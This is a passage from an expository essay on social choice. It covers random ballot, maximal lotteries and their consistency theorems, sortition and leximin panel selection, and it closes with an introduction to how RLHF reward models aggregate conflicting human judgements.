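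Voters must also trust the draw. In Sewell's experience, most voters strongly dislike random ballot, partly because they cannot tell whether the draw was random. He considers this a reasonable concern, since an official who disliked the first result might discard it and draw again. His system of secret numbers is meant to prevent that. He has less sympathy for the other reason he reports, that many voters don't want minorities to have a chance of winning.

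## Lotteries based on majority margins

Random ballot counts only the first choice on the ballot officials draw, so it rarely picks a compromise. A maximal lottery sets the odds from the majority margins between every pair of options, so that no option beats the lottery on average. The French mathematician Germain Kreweras proposed the idea in 1965, and Peter Fishburn studied it in detail in 1984.

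### A game played for majority margins

Suppose two players each secretly name an option. The player whose option a majority prefers wins the majority margin from the other, and if both name the same option, neither wins anything. *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (2026) calls this the Condorcet game. In the original example of a cycle, the first player's winnings are:

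| First player names | Second names A | Second names B | Second names C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 40 | −10 |
| B | −40 | 0 | 50 |
| C | 10 | −50 | 0 |

This is rock, paper, scissors with unequal stakes. A player who always names the same option loses to an opponent who notices, so it is better to choose at random. A maximal lottery is a set of probabilities that at least breaks even on average, whatever the opponent names. Let m(x, y) be the majority margin of x over y, and p(x) the probability of x. Then p is a maximal lottery if, for every option y,

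Σₓ p(x) m(x, y) ≥ 0.

In the example, this gives three requirements:

- Against A, 10p(C) must be at least 40p(B), so C must be at least four times as likely as B.
- Against B, 40p(A) must be at least 50p(C), so A must be at least 1.25 times as likely as C.
- Against C, 50p(B) must be at least 10p(A), so A can be at most five times as likely as B.

The first two make A at least five times as likely as B, and the third makes it at most five times as likely. The only solution is A 50%, B 10% and C 40%. This lottery's expected margin is 0.4 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 0 over A, 0.5 × 40 − 0.4 × 50 = 0 over B, and 0.1 × 50 − 0.5 × 10 = 0 over C. No other lottery beats it, because the expected margin against a lottery is an average of the margins against the options in it.

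John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 guarantees that every set of ballots has a maximal lottery. The game is the same for both players, so an optimal strategy at least breaks even on average. With an odd number of voters and no ties on the ballots, there is exactly one maximal lottery.

If there is a Condorcet winner, an option x that beats every other option by majority, the maximal lottery chooses it with certainty. A lottery that gave any other option a chance would lose to x on average, because x would beat that option whenever it was drawn and would never lose. The rule therefore uses chance only when majorities form a cycle or tie.

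In a cycle of three, each option's chance is proportional to the margin between the other two, which can have the odd effect of lowering an option's chance when its lead grows. If A's lead over B grew from 40 to 60 and the other margins stayed the same, A's chance would fall from 50% to about 42%. Naming A would now win by more against B, so the lottery would have to give a larger chance to C, which beats A.

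A few changed votes can also shift the odds sharply. In the Minneapolis election of 2021, leaving aside the two minor candidates, the maximal lottery gives Worlobah 71%, Arab 23% and Gordon 6%. Changing ten votes could have made Arab the Condorcet winner, raising Arab's chance to 100%. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) points out that a small change in the mix of people can change the odds even if no majority changes direction. It proposes choosing the lottery that does best in the worst case over a range of plausible populations.

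### Merging electorates and adding near-copies

*Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) showed that two consistency conditions lead to maximal lotteries. One of these, population-consistency, requires that two electorates that would choose the same lottery separately also choose it when they vote together.

Composition-consistency applies to options that every voter ranks next to each other, such as three designs for the same library. It requires that adding designs leave the other options' chances unchanged, and that the designs split the library's chance in the proportions they would get if they were the only options. Suppose B in the original example is a library, and majorities over its three designs form a cycle with the same margins of 40, 50 and 10. The designs then split B's 10% chance into 5%, 1% and 4%.

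Brandl and colleagues proved that no rule without chance meets both conditions. The Borda count meets the first but not the second, which is why Y's supporters could win in the earlier example by nominating Z, a slightly worse version of Y. Some rules that always elect a Condorcet winner meet the second condition, but none meets the first. Two districts show why:

| District | Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
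| North | 10 | A, C, B |
| North | 10 | C, B, A |
| North | 10 | B, A, C |
| South | 11 | A, B, C |
| South | 9 | B, A, C |

In the north, the majorities form a balanced cycle, so a rule that treats all voters equally and all options equally must declare a three-way tie. In the south, A is the Condorcet winner. Since A is among the winners in both districts, population-consistency requires it to be among the winners when the districts vote together. But in the combined electorate, B beats A by 29 to 21 and C by 30 to 20, so B should win alone.

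With maximal lotteries, the north gives each option one chance in three, and the south chooses A with certainty. These are different lotteries, so population-consistency doesn't apply. If both districts chose the same lottery, it would also be maximal for the combined electorate, because each combined margin is the sum of the two districts' margins.

Brandl and colleagues proved that among rules that use chance, only maximal lotteries meet both conditions. The proof also makes technical assumptions, such as that the rule almost always returns a single lottery. They see the result as one possible resolution of the dispute between Borda and Condorcet, because maximal lotteries are consistent across electorates, like the Borda count, and also elect Condorcet winners.

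The original proof represented an electorate only by the share of voters who hold each ranking. In *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited*, Brandl and Brandt (2026) extend the theorem to electorates with a definite number of voters, use a weaker continuity condition, and allow irrational probabilities. They also prove that no rule without chance meets both conditions, even if the second requires only that near-copies leave the other options' chances unchanged. But the uniqueness result needs an unlimited number of possible options. If all options must come from a fixed list of four or more, some other rules also meet both conditions, although every lottery they choose is at least approximately maximal.

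### Why chance alone is not enough

Population-consistency and composition-consistency are not among Arrow's conditions. To apply his conditions, we need a group preference between any two lotteries, not just a chosen lottery. In a 1951 passage that Brandl and Brandt quote, Arrow wrote that if the possible choices included probability distributions, the paradox "might be resolved by such a broader concept of rationality".

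Suppose everyone has preferences over all lotteries, and a rule combines these into a collective preference over lotteries. Pareto then applies to lotteries as well as single options. Independence requires the group's preferences among lotteries over A and B to depend only on people's preferences among those lotteries, and likewise for any larger set of options.

Theorists usually assume that everyone ranks lotteries by expected utility and that the group must do so too. In 1977 Ehud Kalai and David Schmeidler proved that, under these assumptions, Arrow's conditions again imply a dictator when there are at least four options.

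The reason is similar to the one behind Sen's theorem on cardinal utility. Suppose a rule puts everyone's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1 and adds them up. Ann gives A, B and C utilities of 1, 0 and 0, and Bob gives them 1/3, 1 and 0. A leads B by 1.33 to 1. If Ann's utility for B rises to 1/2, B leads by 1.5 to 1.33. This rise changes only her preferences about lotteries that include C. Between two lotteries over just A and B, she still prefers the one that gives A the better chance, so the reversal violates independence.

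Brandl and Brandt worked out when a rule can meet these conditions and also treat everyone alike. If people rank lotteries by expected utility and the permitted preferences are reasonably varied, this is possible only if each person divides the options into two classes, such as acceptable and unacceptable, and is indifferent within each. Every strict preference then has the same strength, so comparisons with a third option add no information about it. With at least four options, the only such rule is approval voting, which here ranks lotteries by the expected number of voters who approve of the result.

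This is much narrower than Arrow's unrestricted domain, since it excludes any voter who strictly ranks three or more options. Allowing lotteries therefore doesn't by itself make Arrow's conditions compatible.

### Preferences that are not transitive

Brandl and Brandt next dropped transitivity, for individuals as well as for the group. They kept continuity, under which a small change to a lottery doesn't reverse a strict preference. They also kept convexity, under which someone who prefers p to both q and r also prefers it to any mixture of the two. With a technical symmetry condition, these assumptions let us describe a person's preferences by a number φ(x, y) for every pair of options. It is positive if the person prefers x to y, and φ(y, x) = −φ(x, y). The person prefers lottery p to lottery q if

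Σ p(x) q(y) φ(x, y) > 0,

where the sum covers all pairs x and y. Expected utility is the special case in which φ(x, y) is the difference between the utilities of x and y.

With at least four options and a varied enough range of preferences, a rule can treat everyone alike and satisfy Pareto and independence only if φ(x, y) is always 1, 0 or −1. A person then prefers lottery p to lottery q if, when we draw once from each, p is more likely to give the option they like better. People may still rank the options themselves in any order.

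With at least five options, exactly one such rule exists. It adds up everyone's values of φ. For any two options the total is the majority margin, so the rule compares single options by pairwise majority vote, which can produce cycles. But there is always a lottery that no other lottery beats, and the lotteries with this property are the maximal lotteries. Brandl and Brandt call the rule pairwise utilitarianism, although it doesn't measure how strongly anyone prefers one option to another.

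They illustrate it with 100 delegates choosing among four proposals for dividing a budget. A beats B by 40 votes, B beats C by 10 and C beats A by 10. The best mixture is one sixth A, one sixth B and two thirds C, with no D. Instead of drawing lots, the delegates can average the proposals in these proportions, which gives 25% of the budget to education, 26.7% to transport, 30% to health and 18.3% to the military. The example assumes that the value of extra spending on a department doesn't fall as its budget grows.

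The rule meets independence because the margins among a set of options depend only on how people rank those options. But this applies to the group's preferences between lotteries, not to each option's chance of winning. B is still a spoiler in the original example, because if it withdraws, C beats A by 55 to 45, so C's chance rises from 40% to 100% and A's falls from 50% to zero. Under random ballot, by contrast, adding an option never raises an existing option's chance. With maximal lotteries, only options with no chance of winning can always withdraw without affecting the result.

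### How plausible these preferences are

Experiments offer some support for preferences of this kind. People systematically violate expected utility theory, and in 2018 Butler and Pogrebna found significant evidence of people choosing between lotteries based on which is more likely to give the better result.

Such choices can form a cycle even for someone with a consistent ranking of the prizes. Suppose a person ranks four prizes a, b, c, d and can choose among three lotteries:

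- The first gives c for certain.
- The second gives a with probability 40% and d with probability 60%.
- The third gives b with probability 60% and d with probability 40%.

The first lottery gives a better prize than the second 60% of the time. The second does better than the third 40% of the time and worse 36% of the time, and otherwise both give d. The third does better than the first 60% of the time. Mathematicians call this kind of cycle the Steinhaus–Trybula paradox.

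A more serious objection is that these preferences ignore how much better one result is than another. Suppose a patient prefers full recovery to recovery with a small scar, and either to death. She would have to prefer an operation with a 51% chance of full recovery and a 49% chance of death to one that is certain to leave only the scar. Hardly anyone would choose that way. The assumption is more plausible when the differences between the options are similar in size.

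Pairwise utilitarianism therefore avoids Arrow's result only if everyone in the group weighs risks this way. The argument from population-consistency and composition-consistency doesn't depend on this assumption, since it uses only people's rankings of the options.

### Maximal lotteries or random ballot

The two methods often give very different odds for the same ballots:

| Ballots | Random ballot | Maximal lottery |
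|---|---|---|
| Original cycle | A 45%, B 30%, C 25% | A 50%, B 10%, C 40% |
| The same, with B last on every ballot | A 45%, C 55% | C 100% |
| 49 rank A, C, B; 49 rank B, C, A; 2 rank C, A, B | A 49%, B 49%, C 2% | C 100% |
| 60 rank X, Y, Z; 40 rank Y, Z, X | X 60%, Y 40% | X 100% |

The third row is the earlier example in which random ballot almost never chooses the compromise. Maximal lotteries also avoid random ballot's risk of electing an extreme candidate who would lose to every other candidate.

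Maximal lotteries are not strategy-proof. Suppose one of the 30 voters who rank B, C, A in the original example submits C, A, B instead. The margins become 42, 48 and 10, and the odds become A 48%, B 10% and C 42%. Her lie moves two percentage points from her last choice, A, to her second, C, which is an improvement whatever her utilities. *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences* (Brandt, Lederer and Suksompong, 2022) gives an example with five voters in which the same lie moves 40 points.

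A voter can sometimes gain by misreporting her ranking even when there is a Condorcet winner. Suppose three voters rank A, C, B; B, C, A; and C, A, B. C is the Condorcet winner. If the first voter submits A, B, C instead, she creates a cycle, and each option then has a one-in-three chance of winning. Her expected utility rises if she values C at less than the midpoint between her values for A and B. If she cares only about which lottery is more likely to give the better result, she doesn't gain, because A and B are equally likely to replace C.

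This example comes from *Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes* (Brandt, Lederer and Romen, 2023), which also measures how far strategy-proofness limits compromise. With m options, for m of at least three, no strategy-proof scheme can guarantee a Condorcet winner more than a 2/m chance of being chosen, or 20% for ten options. Gibbard's method of drawing two options at random and holding a majority vote between them reaches this limit, because a Condorcet winner has a 2/m chance of being drawn and then wins the vote. Random ballot does not guarantee it any chance, since a Condorcet winner may be no voter's first choice.

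Arrow's conditions are compatible when everyone prefers the lottery that is more likely to give the better result, but strategic voting remains a problem. Brandt, Lederer and Suksompong proved that, under these preferences and with at least four options, no strategy-proof scheme can treat all voters equally, treat all options equally and always avoid lotteries that everyone would gladly exchange for another. The proof covers three or more voters, except four and six. With three options, a group can meet all these requirements by electing the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise giving each option an equal chance, with adjustments for tied majorities.

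Under maximal lotteries, a voter with pairwise comparison preferences never loses by voting. *Randomized Mechanisms Beyond Expected Utility* (Brandt 2026) reports that Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that, with at least four options and 25 voters, a voter is sometimes better off staying at home under every rule without chance that elects Condorcet winners. Later work reduced the number of voters to 12.

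Neither method lets a party change its rivals' chances by nominating near-copies of its own candidate, but the methods differ in how they divide the party's chance among those copies. Suppose 20 voters rank A > B₂ > B₁, 10 rank A > B₁ > B₂, and 30 rank B₁ > B₂ > A. Random ballot gives A and B₁ a 50% chance each and B₂ none. But if B₁ and B₂ were the only options, B₂ would have a one-in-three chance. When A is running, random ballot ignores how the 30 voters who prefer A rank B₁ and B₂, so it fails the second part of composition-consistency.

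Maximal lotteries also use chance much less often than random ballot does. Of the political elections in the three collections described earlier, 99.2% had a Condorcet winner, whom a maximal lottery would have elected without a draw. Random ballot needs a draw unless everyone has the same first choice. Maximal lotteries would use chance more often in small committees with many options. Brandl and colleagues cite simulations with 15 voters in which the share of cases with a Condorcet winner fell from 98% with three options to 59% with 50. Even so, in simulations with up to 30 options, fewer than four on average had any chance of winning.

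Maximal lotteries rely less on chance than random ballot does, and so do less for minorities. With two options, a maximal lottery is majority rule, so it would give no seats to a minority that loses in every district, the kind of group that Amar designed lottery voting to help. This is a reason to prefer random ballot for anyone who wants chance to give each group its share. Maximal lotteries may be preferable if chance is meant only to settle what majorities leave open. Brandl and colleagues accept that electing a president by any lottery would be highly controversial, and suggest using maximal lotteries for small, frequent decisions, such as where coworkers should have lunch.

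## Choosing decision-makers by lot

Random ballot and maximal lotteries use chance to pick an option. A group can instead use chance to pick the people who will decide, which is called sortition. Officials draw a panel by lot from a wider population. The panel studies the question, then decides it or makes a recommendation. Delannoi, Dowlen and Stone, in *The Lottery as a Democratic Institution*, note that small city-states in ancient Greece and Renaissance Italy used sortition widely, and that it survives in the English-speaking world as the jury.

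If the panel has only one member, and that member's first choice is adopted, sortition is the same as random ballot. Hardly anyone has governed this way. Delannoi and colleagues know of no case in which a lottery alone filled a powerful single office. Venice used lots as only one stage in choosing its doge. Athens drew a new president of its council by lot every day, but that post was largely ceremonial.

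### Arrow's theorem inside the panel

A panel with several members has to combine their preferences, so Arrow's theorem applies to it as it does to an electorate. Drawing the members by lot changes whose rankings are combined, but the theorem still limits how they can be combined.

A random panel is also likely to have the same cycle as the population, if there is one. Suppose 45% of a large population rank A, B, C, 30% rank B, C, A, and 25% rank C, A, B, as in the original example. A panel with an odd number of members has the same majority cycle unless one of the three groups holds more than half the seats. On a panel of 101, the first group gets about 45 seats on average, with a standard deviation of 5, and gets 51 or more about 16% of the time. The other two groups almost never do. The cycle therefore reappears on about 84% of such panels.

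| Members | Chance of the same cycle |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 3 | 20% |
| 11 | 52% |
| 101 | 84% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% |

Small panels avoid the cycle more often than large ones only because they represent the population less accurately. When a panel of 101 has no cycle, it is nearly always because the first group has won a majority of the seats by chance and can impose its whole ranking.

A panel that votes by majority avoids some of random ballot's other faults. An extreme candidate whom only one person in 100 supports has practically no chance of getting a majority on a panel of 101. Compromise candidates also do better. If 40% of the population rank A, C, B, another 40% rank B, C, A, and 20% rank C, A, B, random ballot picks C 20% of the time, while C beats both rivals on about 96% of panels of 101. In the earlier version with 49%, 49% and 2%, however, C beats both on only about 16% of panels,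 because a panel of that size is too small to reliably reflect a lead of two percentage points.

The panel could escape the theorem by drawing one member's ballot at random. But unless members had changed their minds after joining the panel, each outcome would be as likely as if officials had drawn one ballot from the whole population.

### Athens and Ireland

In the fifth century BC, Athens filled most public offices, including the Council of 500, by lot from citizens who volunteered. Scientific American's *Citizens’ Assemblies Are Upgrading Democracy*, by the Harvard computer scientist Ariel Procaccia, describes the kleroterion, the stone machine that selected jurors. It had ten columns of slots, one for each Athenian tribe. A magistrate put the volunteers' bronze tokens in the slots and poured marbles of two colours, say gold and white, into a tube, where they lined up in random order.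 He then released the marbles one at a time, and each decided the fate of the next row of ten citizens. Gold put them on the jury, and white sent them home. Three gold marbles gave a jury of 30 with three members from each tribe.

The best-known modern example is the citizens' assembly that the Irish parliament convened in 2016 to consider the constitutional ban on abortion and other subjects. Organisers chose its 99 members at random to match the population in age, gender and region. The members heard experts and debated the ban over several months.

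They voted by secret ballot in April 2017. On the first ballot, 87% voted against keeping the ban in full. On the second, 56% voted to replace or amend it and 44% to delete it. On the third, 57% voted for a replacement that would leave the matter to parliament. In further ballots, they voted on when abortion should be legal. Allowing it without restriction as to reasons was favoured by 64%, most of whom wanted a limit on the length of pregnancy. Parliament was free to ignore these results, but it held a referendum in 2018, and 66% of voters supported repealing the ban.

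If there is a cycle, successive votes of this kind give power to whoever sets the agenda. The Irish members did not rank keeping, deleting and replacing the ban, so the ballots cannot show whether replacement would have beaten each of the other two head-to-head. A cycle seems unlikely, though, since only 13% wanted to keep the ban in full.

### What the lot changes

Sortition changes decision-makers' incentives. Procaccia compares a citizens' assembly to a legislature whose members have all promised not to run again. Assembly members have no campaign to finance and no party that can refuse to nominate them.

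Choosing decision-makers by lot also gives them more reason to learn about the question. One vote in an electorate of millions almost never affects the result, so a voter gains little by studying the issues. A member of a panel of 101 has a far greater chance of casting the deciding vote. Organisers also provide members with time, expert witnesses and people to argue with.

Whoever convenes a panel usually sets its agenda, as in Ireland, but people chosen by lot can do this too. In Athens, a council chosen by lot prepared the business that the assembly of all citizens voted on. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) describes a body founded in 2019 in the German-speaking community of Belgium as the first permanent chamber of government chosen by lot. Its members pick the topics, and separate citizens' assemblies then make recommendations on them.

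Choosing a panel by lot does not remove the conflict between Arrow's conditions. But months of study and discussion may change the members' rankings, and if the rankings that produce cycles become rare, the panel can safely use pairwise majority voting.

### Does discussion make preferences more orderly?

Ingham found no solid evidence that public discussion prevents cycles. The most direct test is by List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*. They expected discussion to bring preferences closer to being single-peaked, which means that everyone's ranking fits the same ordering of the options along a line. They did not expect it to produce agreement.

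Their data came from nine Deliberative Polls. In such a poll, researchers interview a random sample of the public, send them balanced briefing papers and bring them together for a weekend. The participants talk in small groups with neutral moderators, question panels of experts and politicians, and then answer the original questions again. Across the nine polls, between 132 and 343 people ranked three to five options on each of 13 issues.

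List and colleagues measured how orderly the rankings were by finding the line that fitted the most people and dividing the number it fitted, m, by the total, n. In the original example of a cycle, the best line has B in the middle and fits everyone except the 25 voters who rank B last, so the score is 0.75. With three options and no ties, the score cannot fall below 2/3, and the minimum is lower with more options. A high score makes a cycle less likely but does not rule one out. In the earlier example where 98 of 100 voters have single-peaked preferences, the score is 0.98 and there is still a cycle.

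The average score rose by about 0.10, but the effect depended on how much attention the issue had already received:

| Earlier public attention | Issues | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little: Texas electricity policies, sharing tax revenue around New Haven | 7 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Moderate: goals for Texas electricity | 3 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| High: Australia's head of state, the British monarchy, New Haven's airport | 3 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

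List and colleagues also found that agreement on a first choice fell on nine of the 13 issues, so growing agreement did not make participants' preferences more single-peaked. Learning seems to have contributed. On the ten issues for which the polls tested knowledge, the single-peakedness score rose by 0.147 among participants who ended the weekend better informed and by 0.052 among the rest.

An experiment within the New Haven poll helps to show that the discussion caused the change. Half the participants discussed the airport first, and the other half discussed tax revenue first. In each half, the score for tax revenue rose mostly or entirely while that half was discussing it.

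The evidence is still narrow. Nine of the 13 issues came from polls for electricity companies in Texas, and List and colleagues offer their standard errors, about 0.05 for most of the changes, only as a rough guide. More importantly, all 13 issues had a Condorcet winner both before and after the discussion. The polls therefore show that preferences moved towards a pattern that prevents cycles, but they do not show that discussion removed a cycle at the top of the ranking.

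Much of the later work uses simulations. Rafiee Rad, Braun and Roy, in *Anchoring as a Structural Bias of Deliberation*, modelled groups of 3 to 99 people who take turns announcing their ranking of three options. After each announcement, listeners move their rankings towards the speaker's, by an amount that depends on the speaker's influence. Discussion made preferences more orderly on some measures, but the first speaker had a large advantage. In groups of 26 or more, the group's final ranking was at least as close to the first speaker's original ranking as to anyone else's in about 36% of runs. The figure was about 8% for people who neither spoke first nor had the most influence.

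The first speaker has this advantage because she announces her ranking before anyone has changed theirs. By the time the second speaker announces his, he has already shifted towards hers. Preferences also tended to end up more orderly in runs where the first speaker did especially well, so some of the order may come from following whoever spoke first. The advantage was much smaller when people gave their own opinions at least as much weight as the speaker's. The model also leaves out the reasons people give each other. Rafiee Rad and colleagues suggest that splitting people into small groups, as Deliberative Polls do, would weaken the effect.

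Sahrani (2025), in *Modelling Meta-Agreement through Deliberation*, built a model in which people also revise their beliefs about where the candidates stand. He calibrated it with data from America in One Room, a deliberative experiment. Cycles became rarer when the simulated voters came to share a view of the candidates' positions. But the model fitted the data better when influence depended on people's self-confidence rather than their knowledge. This is consistent with the finding that well-informed participants became more orderly, but it is a reason not to assume that they led the others.

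### Who draws the line?

If organisers present an issue as a choice along one line, participants may learn to see it that way. In *Framing a Deliberation*, Barisione says that the people who structure a discussion hold a form of power, and suggests that competing ways of framing the issue might limit that power.

The New Haven results fit this worry. The score rose most, from 0.52 to 0.80, on sharing tax revenue, where the four options were listed from least to most compulsion: full local control, voluntary agreements between towns, state incentives to share, and a state requirement to share. But this cannot explain all the data, because scores also rose on the goals for Texas electricity, which have no obvious order. Those goals included low cost, environmental quality and, in one of the polls, creating jobs.

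Moderators may also influence participants. In *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, Spada and Vreeland describe an experiment in which students discussed the writing and exam requirements for their course before a binding secret ballot. Some moderators were neutral, while others made a few scripted remarks in favour of one option. The majorities were too large for the remarks to change the result, but in a close vote, swaying a few people would be enough.

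Ottonelli and Porello (2012), in *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement*, object that the agreement supposed to produce single-peaked preferences is very demanding. Participants must agree on which consideration matters, on what the words for it mean, and on the facts that determine where each option belongs on the line. People who all say they want "gender equality" may disagree about whether different retirement ages for men and women promote it. If they must settle such disagreements first, they may find it easier to agree on a ranking, each for their own reasons. Someone whose ranking doesn't fit the line may also look irrational when she is only considering something the line leaves out.

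This objection concerns the source of the order in people's preferences. Preferences can be single-peaked without any such agreement, for instance if people copy the rankings of politicians they trust, and majority voting will then avoid cycles just as well. But if a panel reaches a consistent result because its organisers excluded a consideration, the arbitrary power has moved from whoever sets the order of the votes to whoever designs the discussion.

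### Volunteers and quotas

The simplest lottery gives each person in a population of n an equal chance, k/n, of joining a panel of k. Such a draw can leave out a whole group by chance. A minority that makes up 2% of a large population, for example, has no member on about 13% of panels of 100. *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (2024) notes this problem and examines whether organisers can guarantee better representation while keeping everyone's chances equal.

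The larger problem is that most people decline the invitation. Climate Assembly UK, which the House of Commons commissioned in 2019, sent letters to 30,000 households and got 1,727 volunteers for 110 places. According to Scientific American, 63% of the volunteers had the highest level of education, compared with 27% of the population. People concerned about climate change were also more likely to volunteer.

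Organisers correct for this with quotas. Climate Assembly UK set them for gender, age, region, education, ethnicity, urban or rural residence, and views on climate change. Quotas make the volunteers' chances unequal. If 27% of the 110 places (about 30) go to the 1,088 most educated volunteers, their average chance is 2.8%. The other 639 compete for 80 places, so theirs is 12.5%.

A representative panel therefore requires some inequality in volunteers' chances of selection, but the usual way of filling quotas added more. The organisers used a "greedy" algorithm, which repeatedly picks a random volunteer from the group furthest behind its quota until the panel is full, starting again if it cannot meet the remaining quotas. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias* warns that such algorithms guarantee no minimum chance of selection and may give people with a particular combination of characteristics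 almost none. It proposes estimating how likely each kind of person is to volunteer, then giving volunteers of the less likely kinds a higher chance of selection.

### The leximin algorithm

Bailey Flanigan, Paul Gölz, Anupam Gupta, Brett Hennig and Ariel Procaccia published a fairer method for selecting panels in *Nature* in 2021. Their algorithm assigns a probability to every panel that meets the quotas, then draws one panel according to those probabilities. A volunteer's chance of selection is the total probability of the panels that include him or her. The algorithm sets the probabilities by a rule called leximin, which makes the lowest chance of any volunteer as high as possible. Among the lotteries that achieve this, it makes the second-lowest chance as high as possible, and so on.

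Suppose a panel of two must have one woman and one man, and one rural and one urban member. The volunteers are Ann and Beth, who are urban women, Carl, a rural man, Dora, a rural woman, and Ed, an urban man. Only three panels meet the quotas: Ann with Carl, Beth with Carl, and Dora with Ed. A greedy algorithm that fills the rural place first picks Carl or Dora with equal probability. Ann and Beth can serve only with Carl, so each has a 1/4 chance of being chosen. Leximin gives each panel a probability of 1/3, so Carl has a 2/3 chance and everyone else has 1/3.

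The problem of making the lowest selection chance as high as possible can be treated as a two-player zero-sum game, like the one behind maximal lotteries. One player picks a panel that meets the quotas, the other names a volunteer, and the first player wins if that volunteer is on the panel. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the highest chance that a lottery can guarantee every volunteer equals the first player's chance of winning when both play optimally. In the British case, the second player could name one of the 1,088 most educated volunteers at random. Since a panel contains about 30 of them, no lottery can guarantee every volunteer a chance above about 2.8%.

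Leximin came close to that limit. In simulations of the selection for Climate Assembly UK, the greedy algorithm gave some volunteers a chance below 0.03%, while Leximin gave everybody at least 2.6% with the same quotas. There are far more possible panels than atoms in the universe, so the computer cannot list them all. Instead, it starts with a few panels, finds the best lottery over those, and repeatedly searches for another panel that would improve the lottery, stopping when there is none.

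Organisers in several countries have adopted the algorithm, but later work has found weaknesses. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) points out that volunteers can gain by lying about themselves. Under the quotas from the example, if the volunteers are ten urban women, one rural man, one rural woman and two urban men, leximin gives each urban man a 1/12 chance of selection. If one of them claims to be rural, his chance rises to 5/11, because the algorithm must select rural men often to give the ten urban women a reasonable chance. In larger pools, a lie can make selection certain.

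An alternative rule, minimax, makes the highest chance any volunteer has of being selected as low as possible. This limits the gain from lying, but it often leaves many volunteers with no chance. A third rule, Goldilocks, is designed to avoid both very high and very low chances.

*Maximally Random Sortition* (2026) makes the draw as random as the quotas allow instead of trying to equalise chances. With no other restriction, every panel that meets the quotas is equally likely, as if organisers drew whole panels blindly until one fitted. Doing that would take far too long, so the paper provides a faster algorithm. The method is easy to explain and leaves organisers nothing to adjust except the quotas, but it can make chances less equal. If a second rural man joins the original five volunteers, five panels meet the quotas. Dora and Ed are on only one of them, so each has a chance of 1/5, while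 the other four have 2/5. Leximin would give all six 1/3.

Members may also drop out before the first meeting and leave the panel less representative. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) presents a method for choosing panels that should stay representative when some people leave, while keeping everyone's chance of selection within set limits.

All these methods give up the exact equality of random ballot. The quotas should trouble anyone who defends sortition because it shares power equally, though people who want the panel to resemble the public will see them as necessary. Quotas also balance only the characteristics the organisers list, so they cannot correct for anything else that makes a person willing to spend several weekends on politics.

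### Should panels make the laws?

Most citizens' assemblies only advise, but in *Against Elections* (2014) the philosopher Alexander Guerrero proposed replacing an elected legislature with many separate ones, each responsible for one area of policy, such as health or agriculture. Each would have 300 members chosen by lot for three years, who would hear from experts before deciding.

Guerrero argues that elections hold politicians to account only if voters know what those politicians are doing and whether it works. On complicated subjects most voters don't know this, while the industries affected follow every detail and can help elect sympathetic politicians. If decision-makers were chosen by lottery, those industries would have no campaigns to fund. The political theorist Hélène Landemore adds an argument from competence in *Open Democracy* (2020) and earlier work. A random panel contains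 people with varied experiences and ways of thinking, and she holds that on difficult political questions this variety can matter more than the members' individual ability.

The political scientists Dimitri Landa and Ryan Pevnick reply in *Is Random Selection a Cure for the Ills of Electoral Representation?* (2021) that elections, unlike lotteries, let voters choose people they consider able and give representatives who want to keep their seats a reason to serve the public. Someone chosen by lot will leave after one term however well she does, so voters have no way to punish her if she neglects the work or does a favour for a company that might later employ her.

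Guerrero's supporters can answer that selection by lot should be compared with elections as they are, in which many seats are safe and few voters follow what their representatives do. Rules on gifts and later employment could deter some corruption. But as Delannoi and colleagues point out, the lottery protects only the draw from outside interests, and other safeguards must protect the members from bribes and threats afterwards. Lobbyists could also target the officials and experts who brief the panel.

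Delannoi and colleagues list eight benefits that supporters claim for sortition and consider the prevention of corruption and domination the strongest. They therefore recommend panels that protect the political process, for example by setting and enforcing ethical standards for legislators, over panels that make policy. Landa and Pevnick's objection is weaker against such panels, because elected politicians have an obvious conflict of interest in policing themselves.

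The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects on grounds of consent. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), she argues that a binding panel would require everyone else to defer blindly to members they did not choose and cannot remove. Choosing members who resemble the public doesn't solve this, because they are supposed to change their minds. In the data from List and colleagues, the Condorcet winner changed on eight of the 13 issues during the discussion. By the end, the participants' views represented at best what the public would have thought if it had spent a similar weekend hearing the arguments, rather than what it actually thought.

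Defenders of sortition can reply that citizens also defer on most laws to elected legislators, often ones they did not vote for. Lafont answers that citizens can at least organise to replace those legislators. She would use panels to inform and provoke public debate, and leave the decision to the voters.

The Irish procedure partly meets her objection, because the whole electorate made the final decision. A referendum between a proposal and the existing law has only two options, so it cannot produce a cycle by itself. But whoever writes the proposal still has considerable power. Suppose C is the existing law in the original example. Voters would reject A by 55 to 45, but they would accept B by 75 to 25. A panel that wanted A could therefore propose B first, and then propose A against B in a second referendum, where A would win by 70 to 30.

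## Whether the theorem binds AI systems trained on human judgements

Companies that build chatbots also have to combine the judgements of people who disagree. A chatbot's language model can answer the same prompt in many ways, and the company has to decide which answers the model should favour. The options are the possible answers, and the voters are the people who judge them.

### From comparisons to scores

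The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. As Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) describe it in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, it has three steps:

- Evaluators see a prompt with two answers and choose the better one.
- Developers fit a reward model, which gives every answer a single score, to these choices.
- Developers train the language model to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

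The second step usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which turns scores into probabilities. If r(x) is the score of answer x, the chance that an evaluator prefers x to y is

1 / (1 + e^(r(y) − r(x))).

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring option's chance to 73%. The model treats evaluators as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a common standard. If the evaluators want different things, fitting the scores amounts to holding a vote.

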